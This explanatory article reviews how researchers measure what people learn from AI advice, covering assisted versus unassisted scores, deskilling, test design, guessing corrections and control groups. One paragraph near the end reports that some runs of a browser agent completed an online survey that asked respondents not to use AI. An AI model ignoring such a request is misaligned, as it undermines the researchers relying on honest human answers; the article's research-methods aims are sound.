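# Measuring what people learn from AI advice over repeated interactions

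## What counts as learning from AI advice

A person learns from AI advice when working with an AI system increases their own knowledge of a task and improves the decisions they make without the system. Researchers in education, medicine, psychology and management study this because people in many jobs now make decisions with a system that suggests answers. People usually get better results while they have the advice, but whether they also get better at the task has to be measured separately.

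*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China who were new to radiology. After a lecture and a short workshop, each trainee sorted 30 CT scans of the lung into benign and malignant. For the first 15 scans, one group had an AI system that outlined the suspicious nodule and estimated the probability of cancer. All the trainees read the last 15 scans without AI. The AI group's accuracy on the first batch is *assisted performance*, how well a person does while AI advice is available. Their accuracy on the last batch is *unassisted performance*, and only that score is evidence of what they had learned. Trainees who had started with the AI did better on the last batch than trainees who had never had it.

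In a companion experiment with 336 other trainees, those who never saw the AI classified 67.8% of the scans correctly. Those who had the AI's help on all 30 scans got 75.5% right. Another group saw the AI's markings only during the workshop, classified every scan alone, and got 71.0% right. He et al. call the rise to 75.5% a tool effect and point out that it requires no learning. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, so a trainee who copied every suggestion would have scored 83% without looking at the images. The rise to 71.0% is better evidence of learning, because that group had no AI to copy when classifying the scans. It is also small, about one extra scan in 30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 6.3 percentage points.

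Unassisted scores usually come from a *knowledge test*, a set of task questions that people answer without AI. A *pre-test* comes before the advised work, a *post-test* straight after it, and a *delayed test* days or weeks later. A person's *difference score* is the post-test score minus the pre-test score. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses K₀ and K₁ for what someone can do unassisted before and after a period of AI use, and ΔK = K₁ − K₀ for the change. Researchers want to measure ΔK, and the difference score estimates it from two short tests, but that score also reflects whatever else changed between them.

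A difference score can be negative even after training. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026), 79 students graded the depth of tooth decay on X-rays of 60 tooth surfaces. Four weeks later they had an hour of training, some with AI markings on the images and some without, and the next day they graded 60 new surfaces unassisted. The average score fell from 30.0 to 27.7 in the AI group, a difference score of −2.3, and from 28.8 to 27.4 in the conventional group, a difference score of −1.4. Neither drop was statistically significant, and neither was the gap between the groups. These results don't establish that the training made the students worse. They may have forgotten things in the four weeks before the training, or the second set of X-rays may have been a little harder, although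 the mix of lesions was similar.

Fan's ΔK includes retention and transfer, which a single post-test can easily leave out. *Retention* means still having the knowledge after a delay, and *transfer* means using it on cases that did not come up during the advised work. The dental post-test used new X-rays of the same sort as those in the training, so it measured a modest kind of transfer. It took place only one day after the training, so it could show little about retention.

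### Performance in practice and lasting learning

Psychologists draw a closely related distinction between learning and performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support retention and transfer. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards. Their review covers decades of experiments in which one changed without the other.

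Learning doesn't always show in performance at the time. In a classic 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end and improved little over the first ten days. On day 11 the experimenters put food there, and the rats' errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had always found food there. They had been learning the maze the whole time. Similarly, a newcomer to a city who takes the bus to work may learn the route, but nobody finds out until the newcomer has to drive. Fatigue can hide learning too. Air Force trainees practising a target-tracking task stopped improving as they tired, but a later test, after rest, showed that they had gone on learning.

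Performance during or just after practice can also overstate how much people have learned. Shea and Morgan taught people three patterns of arm movement, with 18 practice trials for each. People who finished one pattern before starting the next moved faster during practice than people who had the three mixed at random, but the mixed group was faster both ten minutes and ten days later. In Rohrer and Taylor's study of geometry problems, students who practised one type of solid at a time solved more problems during practice, but students who had practised a mixture solved more a week later. Bloom and Shuell had students study French vocabulary for 30 minutes, either in one sitting or in three sittings of 10 minutes. The two groups had almost identical scores on an immediate test, but the students who had spread out their study remembered more words after seven days.

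None of these experiments involved AI, but they establish that scores during practice can be a poor guide to later scores. They also suggest a reason to expect the same with AI advice, because the searching, checking and correcting that slow practice down are often what makes the learning last. Fan argues that people may learn less when an assistant takes over those steps. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved more problems than a control group while they had AI, then solved fewer and skipped more once it was gone. The lung-scan trainees showed the opposite result, so the general argument is not enough to tell whether a particular use of AI will reduce learning.

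If a study takes the AI away and tests people in the same session, their unassisted scores still count as performance in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense. The trainees' results on scans 16 to 30 show that they could work without the AI that day, but only a delayed test can show whether they could still do so a month later.

### Learning from AI and learning about AI

*Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) separates two ways people can improve as they work with an AI system over time. *Learning from AI* improves their independent decisions, while *learning about AI* improves how they weigh its advice. In the paper's experiment on predicting house prices, some AI designs helped with the first kind of learning and others with the second.

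Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, represent what a user learns about an AI as a function *m* that maps each case *x* to "trust" or "don't trust". The user revises *m* over many interactions, and the team does better as *m* becomes more accurate. The function does not give the right answer for cases where the AI is wrong.

Two hypothetical trainees, Ana and Ben, read scans with an AI system and are told the correct diagnosis after each one (researchers call this *outcome feedback*). Ana notices that the system is right more often than she is and starts to defer to it, but without it she reads scans just as she did on her first day. Ben studies the outlined nodules and learns which features are associated with cancer. He now reads scans better on his own, but he overrules the system as often as before, and his reasons for doing so are no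 better.

A little arithmetic shows what happens to their joint scores. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *h* the share the person would get right alone, and *w* the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI. With two possible answers, and with the person's errors independent of the AI's, the share they get right together is

J = ah + w·a(1 − h) + (1 − w)·h(1 − a)

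The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the AI is right and the person follows its advice, and the last covers cases where only the person is right and keeps their own answer. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time.

| | Right alone (*h*) | Sides with AI when they disagree (*w*) | Right together (*J*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben at the start | 60% | 50% | 70% |
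| Ana later | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Ben later | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| Someone who copies every suggestion | 60% | 100% | 80% |

Ana and Ben have both gained five points on *J*, but only Ben has become better at reading scans, and *J* does not show that difference. The person who has stopped thinking scores higher on *J* than either of them.

Real data can resemble the bottom row. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether a tutor's praise was appropriate, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. In most conditions, human-AI teams were right less often than that. Novices followed the AI more than experienced people did, which raised their overall accuracy but also led them to accept more of its mistakes.

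Most of the literature nevertheless reports joint scores. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. Studies typically had a single session and no outcome feedback, with a median of 30 trials. Only 10 studies gave feedback in any condition, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. In the three studies with trial-level data, people came to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This is Ana's kind of learning, and it leaves open whether any of them also learned the task.

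To tell whether people have learned the task or learned about the AI, researchers need their unassisted scores and a record of how they respond to right and wrong advice. He and colleagues collected both. Among trainees who had the AI while classifying, those who had also seen it in the workshop rejected its correct calls 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the rest. Both groups rejected its wrong calls about two-thirds of the time. They differed on wrong calls only when the researchers raised the cut-off for a "malignant" call from 50% to 95%, which changes which calls count as wrong. He and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that the workshop group was better at judging when to follow the AI. They may be right, but a trainee who reads scans better will also reject fewer correct calls, even without having learned anything about the AI.

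People can also learn errors from an AI, which medical educators call mis-skilling. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had students classify 60 invented tissue samples with suggestions from an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 more alone. Some kept making the AI's errors when they worked alone, even though the rule was easy and depended only on which colour of cell was more common. A warning that the AI could err reduced the effect, but in a later experiment people who had worked with the AI still made more errors than people who had worked without it.

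### When the advice replaces the learning

*Substitution* occurs when AI advice replaces the thinking through which a person would have gained or kept a skill. It depends on what the person does with the advice, so researchers cannot identify it from a description of the software. Fan distinguishes the kind of help a study assigns from the mental work a person does. For example, a person given hints can click through them passively, while a person given a ready-made answer can check it line by line. The result of the work is not enough to identify substitution either. Greengrass (2026) notes in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that two doctors using the same system can reach the same decision after doing very different amounts of their own reasoning.

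A person who relies on AI may never develop the skill. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, calls this never-skilling, a term from a *Nature Medicine* article by Ke and colleagues. A student who has AI produce every diagnosis and treatment plan may seem fluent throughout training and still be unable to do either alone. Quinn grants that the argument is largely theoretical so far, with early signals from outside the clinic. Never-skilling is hard to detect with a difference score because the student scores low both before and after. Detecting it requires a comparison with similar students who learned without AI.

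People can also lose skills they already have, which is deskilling in the strict sense. The best-known evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which followed experienced doctors at several centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: there were only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The difference in patients seems the most serious problem, because it is like using different questions in the pre-test and post-test without knowing which set was harder. The study is a good enough reason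 to look for deskilling, but it is weak evidence of how much occurs.

Some people decide not to learn what the tool does reliably, and they may be right. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats human skill as an investment. Keeping a worker involved who is less accurate than the AI lowers output today, but the worker builds skill that the firm can fall back on and that other employers value. If the firm hardly ever needs a fallback, the investment may not be worthwhile. Calculators are the usual precedent. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that fears they would destroy pupils' arithmetic proved unfounded, though partly because schools went on protecting the core skills. The article also questions how well the comparison applies to AI, which is now used for judgement and interpretation.

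On a knowledge test, people who sensibly decide not to learn a skill and people who fail to learn it both get low scores that don't improve over time. The two cases differ in whether the person will ever need the skill, which depends on the job.

Catching the AI's mistakes clearly requires skill at the task itself. The European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact uses, but Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not say what competencies the supervisors must have. If someone like Ana knows that the system is poor on a certain type of scan, she can send those scans to a colleague, but this only covers failures people already know about. She has nothing to check a new kind of wrong answer against. Quinn has the same worry about a never-skilled clinician who is given a plausible but false output. The lung-scan trainees who had the AI's help accepted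 about a third of its wrong calls. To reject those, they would have had to see something in the scan that the system got wrong.

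## Writing the knowledge tests

Before writing questions, researchers have to decide what a person who has learned the task should be able to do. They could ask a radiology trainee to list the features of a cancerous nodule (a test of facts), sort new scans (a test of the task), or identify scans that an AI system has misread (a test of spotting wrong advice). People can pass one of these tests and fail another, so researchers should choose based on what people will later have to do without the AI.

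In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested programmers who had just worked with an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. They considered four types of question: finding errors in code, working out what code does, explaining the ideas behind the library, and writing code. They dropped the last type because people would have lost marks for small syntax errors that anyone can fix with a web search. The gap between the two groups was largest on finding errors and smallest on reading code. That breakdown was exploratory, but it suggests that a quiz with only code-reading questions would have shown a smaller effect of AI.

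Researchers can directly test whether people spot wrong advice by showing them cases with suggested answers, some right and some wrong, and having them accept or reject each one. A suitable score is the share of right suggestions they accept minus the share of wrong suggestions they accept. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. If people know the suggestions come from the AI they practised with, the score will also reflect what they have learned about that AI. Leaving the source unnamed makes the score a closer measure of task knowledge.

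Some questions are also easier than others to answer without thinking. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, gives the example of a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, where the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. An AI system correctly reports that the evidence is insufficient. Trattner calls a question *copyable* if it requires only this verdict, because people can repeat the AI's answer. A *check-requiring* question lists several changes to the trial and has people pick the one that would change the verdict. Running the trial in adults who rarely exercise would change the verdict, but running it for ten weeks instead of eight would not. To answer, people have to compare the trial's participants with the people the claim is about, because the AI's verdict doesn't include that comparison.

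### Matching the questions

A pre-test and a post-test need different questions, so that people can't just remember their answers, but the two tests must be equally hard. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, solved this in their experiments on nutrition advice. People saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact had three questions with different meals. Gajos and Mamykina randomised which of the three each person saw in the pre-test, during practice and in the post-test.

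Suppose that, without any learning, 80% of people would get question A right, 60% question B and 40% question C. If everyone takes A first and C last, the average score falls by 40 percentage points, and in the opposite order it rises by 40. If a third of the people take the questions in each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, the average is 60% at every stage. In a small study, it is safer to assign equal numbers of people to each order than to leave the numbers to chance. This balances only the group average, so any one person may still get the hardest question last.

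Matched questions can be very similar. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) analyses a 12-question pre-test and a 12-question post-test that differed only in their numbers or labels. Such tests are likely to be equally difficult, but people may succeed by repeating a procedure they don't understand. Trattner's question families vary more, with the same sports-drink claim appearing alongside evidence that supports it, contradicts it, or comes from the wrong people. Without that variation, a person could learn to answer "insufficient" whenever a sports drink came up.

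True and false statements also need to be balanced across the tests. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026), which examined a large set of classroom polls, found that students tended to answer "True", so true statements were much easier than false ones. If six of eight statements are true on the pre-test and only two on the post-test, scores can fall even if nobody has forgotten anything.

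A pilot study will catch many faults that the question writers miss. Shen and Tamkin went through five versions of their quiz. They checked that people who did well on each question also tended to do well overall, and that no question was far too easy or too hard. Screen recordings from one pilot showed people scrolling to find answers in the code of other questions, so the researchers split the quiz across several pages. Wording can also spoil a question. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) describes a question that barely separated stronger from weaker students, because their answers depended mostly on whether they knew the definitions of certain words.

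### New cases, delays and wrong lessons

To measure transfer, the post-test has to include cases that differ from the practice cases. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sorts new claims by their distance from the practice claims. Near-transfer claims have the same subject and the same kind of evidence. Intermediate claims keep the subject but need a different kind of evidence, and far-transfer claims need the same strategy on another subject. For someone who practised on the sports drink, a far case might be a reading app meant for adults learning a second language but tested only on children. The test shouldn't tell people which rule to use, since people seldom notice without prompting that a rule they know applies to a new case. Each distance also needs several different claims, because a single far-transfer question may be hard for reasons unrelated to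 its distance.

The right delay depends on how long people will go without the AI in real life. Trattner proposes 7 to 14 days as an example, with longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly in their work or education. Fan reviews recent studies, including one that tested people again after a week and another that gave a surprise test after 45 days. A delayed test needs new questions, so a study on the nutrition model would need a fourth question for each fact. Researchers also need to recruit extra people because some won't return. If they need 100 people per group at the delayed test and expect 80% to return, they need to start with 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 per group, and somewhat more if 100 is a strict minimum.

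Studies often use an AI that is always right, as Gajos and Mamykina did. This keeps the experiment simple, but such a study can't show whether people learn an AI's mistakes. A study can detect this mis-skilling only if the AI errs during practice, preferably on a recognisable type of case, and the post-test includes new cases of that type. Suppose an AI misreads every scan with a certain harmless scar but reads all others correctly, and a trainee learns to read scans exactly as it does. The trainee would score 100% on a test without scarred scans and 80% on a test where a fifth of the scans have scars, despite getting every scarred scan wrong. Because the overall score can hide the error, researchers should report scores on those cases separately.

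Researchers can't rely on people to notice an AI's errors for themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who never learned the correct answers found an AI that had been wrong on every earlier question as persuasive as one that had always been right.

### Guessing, floors and ceilings

On multiple-choice questions people get some answers right by luck, and this makes learning look smaller than it is. Let *K* be the share of the answers a person knows, and suppose they guess at random among *m* options on the rest. Their expected score is

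S = K + (1 − K)/m

and if *K* rises from K₀ to K₁, the expected difference score is

S₁ − S₀ = (K₁ − K₀)(1 − 1/m)

Guessing raises pre-test scores more than post-test scores, because people know less at the start and guess more often. If someone goes from knowing 40% of the answers to knowing 60%, and guesses the rest, their expected score on four-option questions rises from 55% to 70%, a gain of 15 points instead of 20. On true-or-false questions it rises from 70% to 80%, a gain of only 10.

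Dividing the difference by (1 − 1/m) corrects for this if people guess at random, but they often don't. The light and spectroscopy evaluation covered 26 questions and 3,205 students, and guessing mattered most on questions where only one or two of the wrong options attracted many answers. A four-option question with two absurd options is close to a true-or-false question. In a study of AI advice, one good wrong option is the answer the AI gives when it errs. A person who has learned the AI's error will then choose it consistently, and may score below the guessing level.

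Cor and Sood point out in *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* that guessing is at least as common when a question has no "Don't know" option as when it has one. But if a test includes the option and working with an AI makes people more confident, they may choose "Don't know" less often afterwards, and their scores will rise because they guess more. According to *Using guess*, a guide to software that corrects learning estimates, guessing is not a serious issue on open-ended questions. These take longer to mark, but Fan cites work in which tests marked by a language model reached conventional levels of reliability with as few as 14 open-ended questions.

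The test should also be neither too easy nor too hard. A person who gets 11 of 12 questions right on the pre-test can gain only one more, however much they learn (a *ceiling effect*). In the data behind *Dependent Latent Class Models*, 80% of the participants fell into a proficient group and the two teaching methods gave similar results, which could happen if most people could already pass the test. If the questions are so hard that everyone guesses on both tests, modest learning won't show (a *floor effect*). When each question has four options, a pilot average of around 50% on the pre-test leaves room for scores to rise or fall.

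Gajos and Mamykina adjusted for the ceiling by dividing each person's gain by the most they could have gained. On a two-question test, a person who improves from one right answer to two scores the maximum of 1, while a person who improves from none to one scores 0.5. Both improved by one question, and either could have done so by luck if the question had two choices. Even with this adjustment, the test still needs to be suitably difficult.

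### Feedback on the tests

People like to know how they did on a test, but telling them can teach them the material. On the pre-test, Gajos and Mamykina told participants only whether each answer was right. Participants in their pilot had preferred to get some feedback, and earlier work with the same task had found that this kind taught people no more than giving no feedback. But with only two options, telling people they are wrong reveals the right answer, so this feedback is safe only if later questions use different cases and knowing one answer doesn't reveal the rule.

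On the post-test they gave full explanations as well, since they had no more questions to ask about that fact. A study with a delayed test has to wait until after that test to do this. Trattner makes an exception for false claims that could harm people who go on believing them. Researchers should correct those promptly, in the same way for every group, and treat the correction as part of what they are testing.

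### Keeping outside AI out of online tests

It is hard to ensure that people taking an unassisted test online don't use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people in the no-AI group used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform where they could record screens, and the recordings showed no forbidden use in the pilots that followed.

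Secret AI use on a post-test can reverse a study's result. Suppose that, without help, people who practised with AI would average 50% on the post-test and a comparison group would average 60%. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second use a chatbot that gets everything right, the averages become 65% and 64%. Something similar may have happened on a learning platform that Fan describes, with data on 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students' scores fell on supervised retention tests and rose on unsupervised work.

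How much cheating to expect depends on where participants are recruited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey on two recruitment sites and flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk as likely AI users, mainly from records of copying and pasting. Asking people directly was less useful, because nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI. When the researchers asked another Prolific group of 50 at the start not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but they had flagged only four people in the original group, so the drop could be chance. When they blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they got many useless answers, and at least a quarter of respondents still seemed to be using AI.

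These methods work less well for knowledge tests, because people can answer a multiple-choice question without pasting anything. They can also photograph the question with a phone, which a screen recording won't show. Multiple-choice answers have no writing style to examine, although style was the most common clue for the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) who had noticed AI-written answers from crowdworkers. A chatbot can also answer questions that require checking. When the result depends on a small difference, supervised testing is worthwhile.

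Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that other researchers have exaggerated the damage AI does to online surveys, partly by confusing people who get help from a chatbot with software agents that take surveys on their own. One of them works for Prolific, but the distinction is useful. For a knowledge test, people who get help from a chatbot are the more immediate worry. Agents may also be easier to deter. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave three browser agents a survey that asked respondents not to use AI. Claude's and Gemini's agents refused on every attempt, and Perplexity's completed the survey in 7 of 30. Adding such a request takes so little effort that any online test can include one.

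### How long the test should be

A short test measures one person imprecisely, even if its questions are perfect. Someone with a true success rate of 50% would get half of all possible questions of this kind right. On a test of *n* such questions, their score varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.5 × 0.5) questions. The table compares a test of 8 questions with a test of 32.

| | 8 questions | 32 questions |
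|---|---|---|
| Chance standard deviation, in questions | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Chance standard deviation, in percentage points | 18 | 9 |
| Usual range of scores for a true rate of 50% | 2 to 6 right | 11 to 21 right |
| Chance that this person scores 75% or more | 14% | 0.4% |
| True rates compatible with a score of 50% (95% interval) | 22% to 78% | 34% to 66% |

On the eight-question test, about one in seven people with a true rate of 50% will get at least six questions right and look fairly skilled. About one in nine people with a true rate of 75% will get four or fewer right. A supervisor can learn almost nothing from a score of 4 about whether someone can work alone, but can rule out a true rate near 50% with some confidence if the score is 0 or 8.

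The long test can separate someone at 50% from someone at 75% fairly reliably, but it can't separate 50% from 60%, because that gap is only about one standard deviation. Halving the chance error takes four times as many questions. Getting it down to 5 points would take 100 questions, and by then boredom would probably affect the scores.

Short tests are much better suited to comparing groups than to judging individuals. If 100 people with true rates near 50% each answer eight questions, the chance error in their average from this source is only about 1.8 percentage points. Gajos and Mamykina divided eight facts among three conditions, so each person had only two or three post-test questions per condition. That is far too few to judge an individual, but each experiment had more than 200 people. However, if everyone answers the same eight questions, the result may depend on those questions,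 and adding participants won't show whether it holds for others.

### A 2026 proposal for testing verification skill

Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer* paper, published in September 2026, combines many of these choices in a plan for studying people who use AI to check whether claims are true. The plan centres on two quantities. The *Epistemic Transfer Effect* compares two groups who practised in different ways. It is the difference in their average accuracy when they later judge new claims without the AI. The *Tool-Removal Cost* is how much better people do with the AI than without it, measured straight after practice. This gap doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill or become dependent, despite the name.

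People first judge some claims unassisted. The researchers then assign each person at random to one of four groups. The first group sees the AI's verdict before judging each claim. The second sees the evidence and commits to a judgement before seeing the verdict. The third checks claims without AI, and the fourth does something unrelated for the same length of time. Immediately afterwards, people in the AI groups judge more claims, with the AI switched on or off at random. After an interval such as 7 to 14 days, everyone takes the delayed test on claims they haven't seen. Because the claims in between may teach people something, Trattner suggests that a random part of each group skip them.

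The plan has two comparison groups because the answer can depend on which one is used. Trattner imagines delayed scores of 70% after AI practice, 70% after practice without AI and 60% after the unrelated activity. In this example, the AI practice taught people something, but no more than they would have learned by checking claims themselves.

Nobody has yet shown that the full plan works. Trattner illustrates it with a study of 552 US adults who practised on ten health claims. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims. Those who had seen the evidence first did slightly worse than those who had seen the answer first (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00), but the result was too uncertain to show either that the groups differed or that they were practically equal. The study also lacked the group with no practice and used fixed sets of claims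 for each stage, so it can't show how much anyone learned. In the test straight after practice, scores fell by 19 to 28 points between the first four claims, when the AI was available, and the last four, when it wasn't. Because the claims with AI always came first, tiredness or practice could have contributed to the drop. The AI was always right, so the study didn't test whether people learn wrong lessons from it.

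In the theory paper that followed in October, Trattner predicts that people will learn more from an AI they believe is fallible, because they will check its verdicts more often. The advantage should disappear when the practice questions already require a check. So far, the only support comes from simulations that have the theory's assumptions built in.

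## Choosing the comparison: control groups, feedback and removal of the AI

Suppose people get 50% on a knowledge test, work with an AI for an hour, and get 58% on a second test. The AI may have taught them something, but they may also have improved by doing the task, by seeing on the first test what the questions were like, or by learning the right answers from outcome feedback. To work out how much of the gain came from the AI, researchers need a comparison group to estimate what the same people would have scored without it.

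### Scores that rise without any AI

Researchers call improvement from repeating a task or test a *practice effect*, and it can be large. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) summarises meta-analyses of repeated cognitive ability testing. Scores rose by 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people took the same test again, and by 0.22 or 0.23 when they took a different version. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, these rises are about 8 and 4.5 points. By comparison, seeing the AI in the workshop raised the lung-scan trainees' accuracy by about three points. A new version that differs only on the surface often raises scores almost as much as the identical test, which is a drawback of post-tests that only change the numbers in each question.

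These figures come from tests of general abilities, so they may not apply to every knowledge test. Someone who doesn't know that avocados are fatty won't find out by answering the question twice. But people can get better at sorting scans or solving puzzles with practice, even with little or no feedback.

*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three causes of such gains. People's ability may increase, factors such as nerves may interfere less the second time, or people may pick up tricks that work only on that test. Only the first is learning in the sense used here. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* cites an analysis in which scores rose until the third test and then levelled off. Researchers who have time could therefore give people one or two practice tests before the pre-test, so that less of the practice effect falls between pre-test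 and post-test.

In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first judged 100 cells alone and were told the right answer after each one. Next they practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally they judged more cells with neither AI nor feedback. Accuracy rose between the first and last phases in all three groups, by 2.6, 3.0 and 3.8 percentage points. Every group had seen the AI in some form, so we can't tell from these rises whether it helped. Most novices would probably learn something from judging 100 cells with feedback, and the chance of a $4 bonus in the last phase may have made them try harder.

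The same experiment gives much better evidence on how the form of the AI's output affects learning. One group saw cautious probabilities, another saw more confident ones, and the third saw only the AI's verdicts. Only the first group became better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave came closer to how often the cells were cancerous. Their calibration error fell by about a third. All three groups had the same practice, feedback and bonus, so none of those can explain why only one group improved.

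### The three-phase design

The usual solution is to have people do the task alone, then with advice, then alone again, while a control group goes through the same three phases without the AI. Researchers assign people to the groups at random and calculate

effect of the AI = (AI group's post-test − pre-test) − (control group's post-test − pre-test)

If the AI group goes from 50% to 58% and the control group from 50% to 55%, the estimated effect of the AI is 3 percentage points. The other 5 points come from practice, the tests, and anything else both groups had.

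The subtraction removes only what affects both groups equally. People who have just done badly on a pre-test may study the AI's explanations more closely than they otherwise would, which nobody in the control group can do. To check for this, researchers can use a Solomon four-group design, in which half of each group skips the pre-test. This design needs many more people, so it makes most sense when the AI's real users won't take a test first.

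The result also depends on what the control group does in the middle phase.

| What the control group does | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Something unrelated | Whether practice with the AI teaches anything |
| The same cases alone | Whether the AI adds to ordinary practice or reduces its value |
| The same cases, with the right answer after each | Whether the AI teaches more than outcome feedback does |
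| The same cases, with written explanations but no AI | Whether people need the AI or only the information |

Trattner's plan has the first two of these groups. The last group matters when an AI explains its suggestions. If people learn that lentils are high in fibre, they may have learned it because an AI answered their questions or just because they read it. Researchers can distinguish these two causes by giving each person in the control group a copy of the explanations that someone in the AI group received. If both groups learn equally well, a leaflet with the same explanations would have taught people as much as the AI did.

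If only the AI group gets feedback, a study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the feedback. Suppose average post-test scores would be 55% after practice alone, 57% with the AI, 63% with outcome feedback, and 70% with both. Comparing the last group with the first shows a 15-point gain, but feedback alone would have produced 8 points of it. With all four groups, researchers can also see that the AI adds 2 points without feedback and 7 points with it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), an experiment on self-confidence, people worked alone, then with an AI, then alone again, and only some got feedback after each question. Every group worked with the AI, so the experiment could isolate the effects of feedback but not the effect of having an AI.

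Researchers also have to decide whether to give both groups the same number of cases or the same amount of time. AI usually makes people faster, so if both groups do 30 cases, the AI group may spend half as long thinking about the task. If both groups work for an hour, the AI group may see twice as many cases. Employers probably care more about the second comparison, because workers who finish early usually get more work. Either choice is reasonable, but the results can differ, so a study should record both the time spent and the number of cases.

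### The help people get and how they use it

Researchers can give an AI to only one group, but they can't fully control who uses one. Some people in the AI group never use it, and some in the control group secretly use one of their own, as a third of the control group did in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot. Suppose that using the AI lowers a person's post-test score by 10 points, and that 80% of the AI group and 20% of the control group use it. The groups' average scores will differ by only 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points.

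The safer method is to compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, because comparing people who used the AI with those who didn't gives up the benefit of random assignment. The safer comparison estimates the effect of giving people access to the AI. Dividing the 6-point difference in scores between the groups by 0.6, the difference in the share of users, estimates the effect of using the AI for people who used it only because they were in the AI group. This division is valid only if being in the AI group affects scores solely through use of the AI.

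Comparing heavy and light users within the AI group has the same problem. Imagine an AI that has no effect on learning. Of the 200 people who have it, 100 are weak at the task and would get 50% on the post-test, and 100 are strong and would get 80%. If 80 of the weak people and 20 of the strong people ask the AI for answers, those who ask will average 56%, and the rest will average 74%. Anyone who saw only those averages would think that asking for answers lowers scores by 18 points.

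Adjusting for pre-test scores helps but can't remove differences in motivation, tiredness or interest that the pre-test didn't measure. Fan finds this weakness across the experiments on AI and skill. Three of the research teams whose studies Fan reviewed randomly assigned the kind of help, such as hints or complete answers. None randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

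In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a boss by working out what had gone wrong in a business and proposing a solution. People with an AI assistant wrote much better replies than the control group. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI, and the AI group did no worse. Less educated people who had used the AI did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. These comparisons are randomised, but the follow-up questions don't test whether people would solve a new problem.

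Cruces and colleagues then divided the AI group by how heavily people had relied on the assistant and how much effort they had put into the task. Follow-up scores were substantially higher only among people who had both used the assistant heavily and sustained their effort. This fits the idea that people learn from AI when they keep thinking, but people who try hard in one part of a study probably also try hard in the next.

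A better way to study use is to vary the help itself, by giving some people hints and others answers, or by making help cost more for some people than for others. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, described a chess study that compared students who could call for AI help whenever they liked with students whose help was regulated by the system. Students who controlled the help themselves learned less, even though they knew they were relying on it too much.

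### Three experiments on fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people solved 12 fraction problems and then three more. One group had a chat assistant running GPT-5 for the first 12, and the control group worked alone throughout. According to the project's website, the AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, which everyone did alone, and the control group solved 73%. The AI group scored 0.42 standard deviations lower (*d* = −0.42). The August 2026 version of the paper has slightly different figures, 74% for the control group and a *d* of −0.45.

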